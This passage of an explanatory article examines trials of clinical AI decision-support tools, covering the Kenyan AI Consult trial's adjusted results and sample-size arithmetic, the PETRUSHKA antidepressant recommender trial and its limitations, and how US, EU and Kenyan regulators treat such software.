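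### How the adjusted result points the other way

More patients had treatment failures with the tool (102) than without it (94), yet the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 indicates lower odds of failure with the tool. This can happen if most patients treated with the tool attend clinics that see sicker people. The tool can then look harmful overall even if it reduces failures at every clinic, much as the better treatment in the earlier example looked worse because doctors gave it mostly to severe cases. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion.

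The Kenyan trial had imbalances of this kind. One clinic had 24 patients in the control group and 329 in the tool group, while another had 585 and 90. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain why the crude and adjusted results differ, but these imbalances are a likely reason. The adjustment also accounted for differences between officers, so a busy officer with an unusual number of failures would have influenced the adjusted result less than the crude one. Randomising officers separately within each clinic, as Penda did in 2025, would have made such imbalances less likely.

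The adjusted figure is the better estimate, and the adjustment was part of the main analysis. But with so few failures, the figure depends on the statistical model more than is ideal. Its interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. In absolute terms, Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. A modest benefit is therefore quite possible, as are no effect and a slight harm. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The 23% is the estimated reduction in the odds of failure after adjustment, and the actual number of failures did not decrease.

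### How many patients a trial needs

For a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level of significance, the number of patients in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates. Agweyu and colleagues planned for a fall from 2% to 1%, which needs about 2,300 patients per group. Halving a failure rate is a lot to ask of a tool that comments on notes. A fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, close to what the adjusted odds ratio suggests, needs about 10,800 per group.

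That is before allowing for clustering. Patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so each additional one adds less information. The sample has to grow by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of patients per officer and ρ measures how alike their results are. The Kenyan team planned for about 90 patients per officer and a factor of 1.5, which corresponds to a ρ of less than 0.006. Even that slight similarity raises the requirement from 10,800 to 16,200 per group, or 32,400 altogether. The trial analysed 9,347.

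Detecting effects on rarer outcomes takes far more participants. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. He was probably referring to hospital admissions and deaths, for which the paper gives a figure of over 100,000.

The antidepressant team has an easier task because recovery from depression is neither rare nor certain. But in the constructed trial described earlier, the recovery rate was only 46.5% with the model, against 43.5% when everyone was given sertraline. Detecting that difference would take about 4,300 patients per group, even without clustering.

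The team could save a lot of effort by asking each doctor to write down a choice first, and then randomising only the patients for whom the model disagrees. In that example, the model disagrees with sertraline for 30% of patients, and following its recommendation raises their recovery rate from 40% to 50%. The trial would need only about 385 patients per group, and the team would have to screen roughly 2,600 to find them. However, this design would not measure how the tool affects doctors when it agrees with them, for example by reassuring them or taking up their time.

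### PETRUSHKA

PETRUSHKA is a recommender for the same decision as the antidepressant team's, but it learned from patient outcomes. Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*, explain how they built it. They first used the records of 187,757 patients in English general practices to predict how depressed a patient would be after eight weeks on fluoxetine, a common antidepressant, and how likely she would be to stop taking it. They then used randomised trials to estimate how each of the other drugs compares with fluoxetine. For symptoms, they had the individual data of about 40,000 participants in 130 trials, and could allow the differences between drugs to vary with traits such as age, severity and sleep problems. The two parts combine as

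predicted result on drug X = predicted result on fluoxetine + difference between X and fluoxetine

Suppose ordinary records are used to predict a depression score of 12 on fluoxetine for the 46-year-old woman who sleeps badly, and trials suggest that mirtazapine lowers scores by one point more in patients like her. Her predicted score on mirtazapine is then 11. This approach is sensible because it uses the records to predict how patients fare on one drug and takes the comparison between drugs from trials, where the reasons for choosing a drug can't distort it.

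The tool estimates side effects in a similar way, starting from the drug paroxetine. The patient says which side effects she most wants to avoid. The final ranking gives equal weight to symptoms, the chance of stopping treatment and side effects, and divides the weight for side effects according to her preferences. Doctor and patient see the top three drugs and choose together. The developers chose the equal weights, so the tool still contains some human judgement.

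Cipriani, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder*, randomised 540 adults in Brazil, Canada and the UK to the PETRUSHKA tool or to usual care. Of the 493 in the main analysis, 17% of the PETRUSHKA group had stopped the prescribed drug within eight weeks, compared with 27% of the usual-care group (relative risk 0.62, 95% interval 0.44 to 0.88). Fewer of the PETRUSHKA group stopped because of side effects (9% against 16%). The trial's *End of Trial Report* (2026) wrongly says that patients were around 40% more likely to continue. The proportion who stopped was nearly 40% lower with the tool, but the proportion who continued was 83% rather than 73%, a relative increase of about 14%.

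The results for symptoms are much less certain. Patients' ratings of their depression did not differ significantly between the groups at eight weeks. At 24 weeks, the average score was 7.1 with the tool and 9.2 without it, on a scale from 0 to 27. But only 129 patients in each group supplied a score, fewer than half of those randomised, and they knew whether the tool had helped to choose their drug. Assessors who did not know this found no significant difference at either point, according to Psychiatric News Alert's *Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool* (2026). The difference in patients' ratings may reflect a real improvement that the assessors missed, but expectation and missing data could also explain it.

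Continuing treatment is a proxy too. It suggests that patients can tolerate a drug, but patients who helped choose their drug may also stay on it longer. In HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD*, Cipriani said that the trial can't separate the effect of better matching from that of involving patients in the decision.

A simpler explanation is that part of the benefit may also come from steering people towards a few drugs that are generally easier to keep taking, with little personalisation involved. Mirtazapine, escitalopram and vortioxetine made up 81% of prescriptions in the PETRUSHKA group, while 52% of the usual-care group got sertraline. The tool estimates the chance of stopping by applying the same odds ratio for each drug to every patient, so on that measure it ranks the drugs in the same order for everyone. A trial could test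 this explanation with a control group whose doctors offered those three drugs by default.

The trial had far too few patients outside primary care to support some commentators' conclusion that the tool helps general practitioners more than psychiatrists. Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026) reports that in primary care 36 of 226 patients stopped with the tool and 66 of 234 without it, and that there was no significant difference among psychiatrists' patients. Subtracting the primary care numbers from the trial's totals leaves 33 patients, and five of the 15 with the tool stopped, compared with three of the 18 without it. The conclusion is still plausible, since psychiatrists know more about these drugs.

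PETRUSHKA compared a whole package with usual care, and the control group had no recommender, so the trial's success doesn't show that outcome data make better labels than expert judgement. Just as many patients might have kept taking their drugs if the same tool had used rankings supplied by psychiatrists. Testing that would require a third group that used the same screens and preference questions with a ranking learned from expert labels.

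### What regulators require

In the United States, a developer may not need any evidence to sell a treatment recommender, because the FDA does not review software before sale if the Cures Act excludes it from the definition of a device. To be excluded, software must let professionals review the basis for its advice, work from ordinary medical information, and not analyse images or signals. The FDA's 2026 guidance also relaxed an earlier position on software that gives a single recommendation. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules for this software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

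Recommenders that fail these criteria are devices, and the evidence they need depends on their risk. The maker of a moderate-risk device can often show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which may not require a new clinical trial. High-risk devices need full approval, which requires scientific evidence that they are safe and effective, normally including clinical studies.

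The European Union's Medical Device Regulation covers more of this software, because a program that informs treatment decisions for individual patients generally counts as a device even if a doctor makes the final choice. Such software is in at least class IIa, the second-lowest main risk class. It moves up to IIb if a bad decision could seriously worsen someone's health or lead to surgery, and to III, the highest, if it could cause death or irreversible harm. In all these classes, an independent organisation called a notified body checks the manufacturer's evidence. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the device rules, including those for classifying software.

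The manufacturer must carry out a clinical evaluation, but the regulation requires a new clinical investigation by default only for class III and implantable devices, with some exceptions. Under EU guidance on software, the manufacturer needs evidence that the output is linked to the patient's condition, that the software processes its inputs correctly, and that it performs as intended in the target patients. Past records can sometimes provide the last of these. The regulation counts "a positive impact on patient management" as a clinical benefit, as well as measurable outcomes that matter to patients, so a manufacturer may not have to show that patients live longer or feel better.

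The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, goes further on labels by requiring the technical documentation for high-risk systems to cover where the training data came from and how the developer labelled them. High-risk systems include AI medical devices that a notified body must assess, but these duties do not yet apply to medical devices.

Kenya's device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. Neither the US nor the EU requires a randomised trial for most treatment recommenders, and neither has a general rule against using expert opinion as the reference standard. A hospital that wants evidence of clinical benefit will usually have to either ask the vendor for a trial or help run one.
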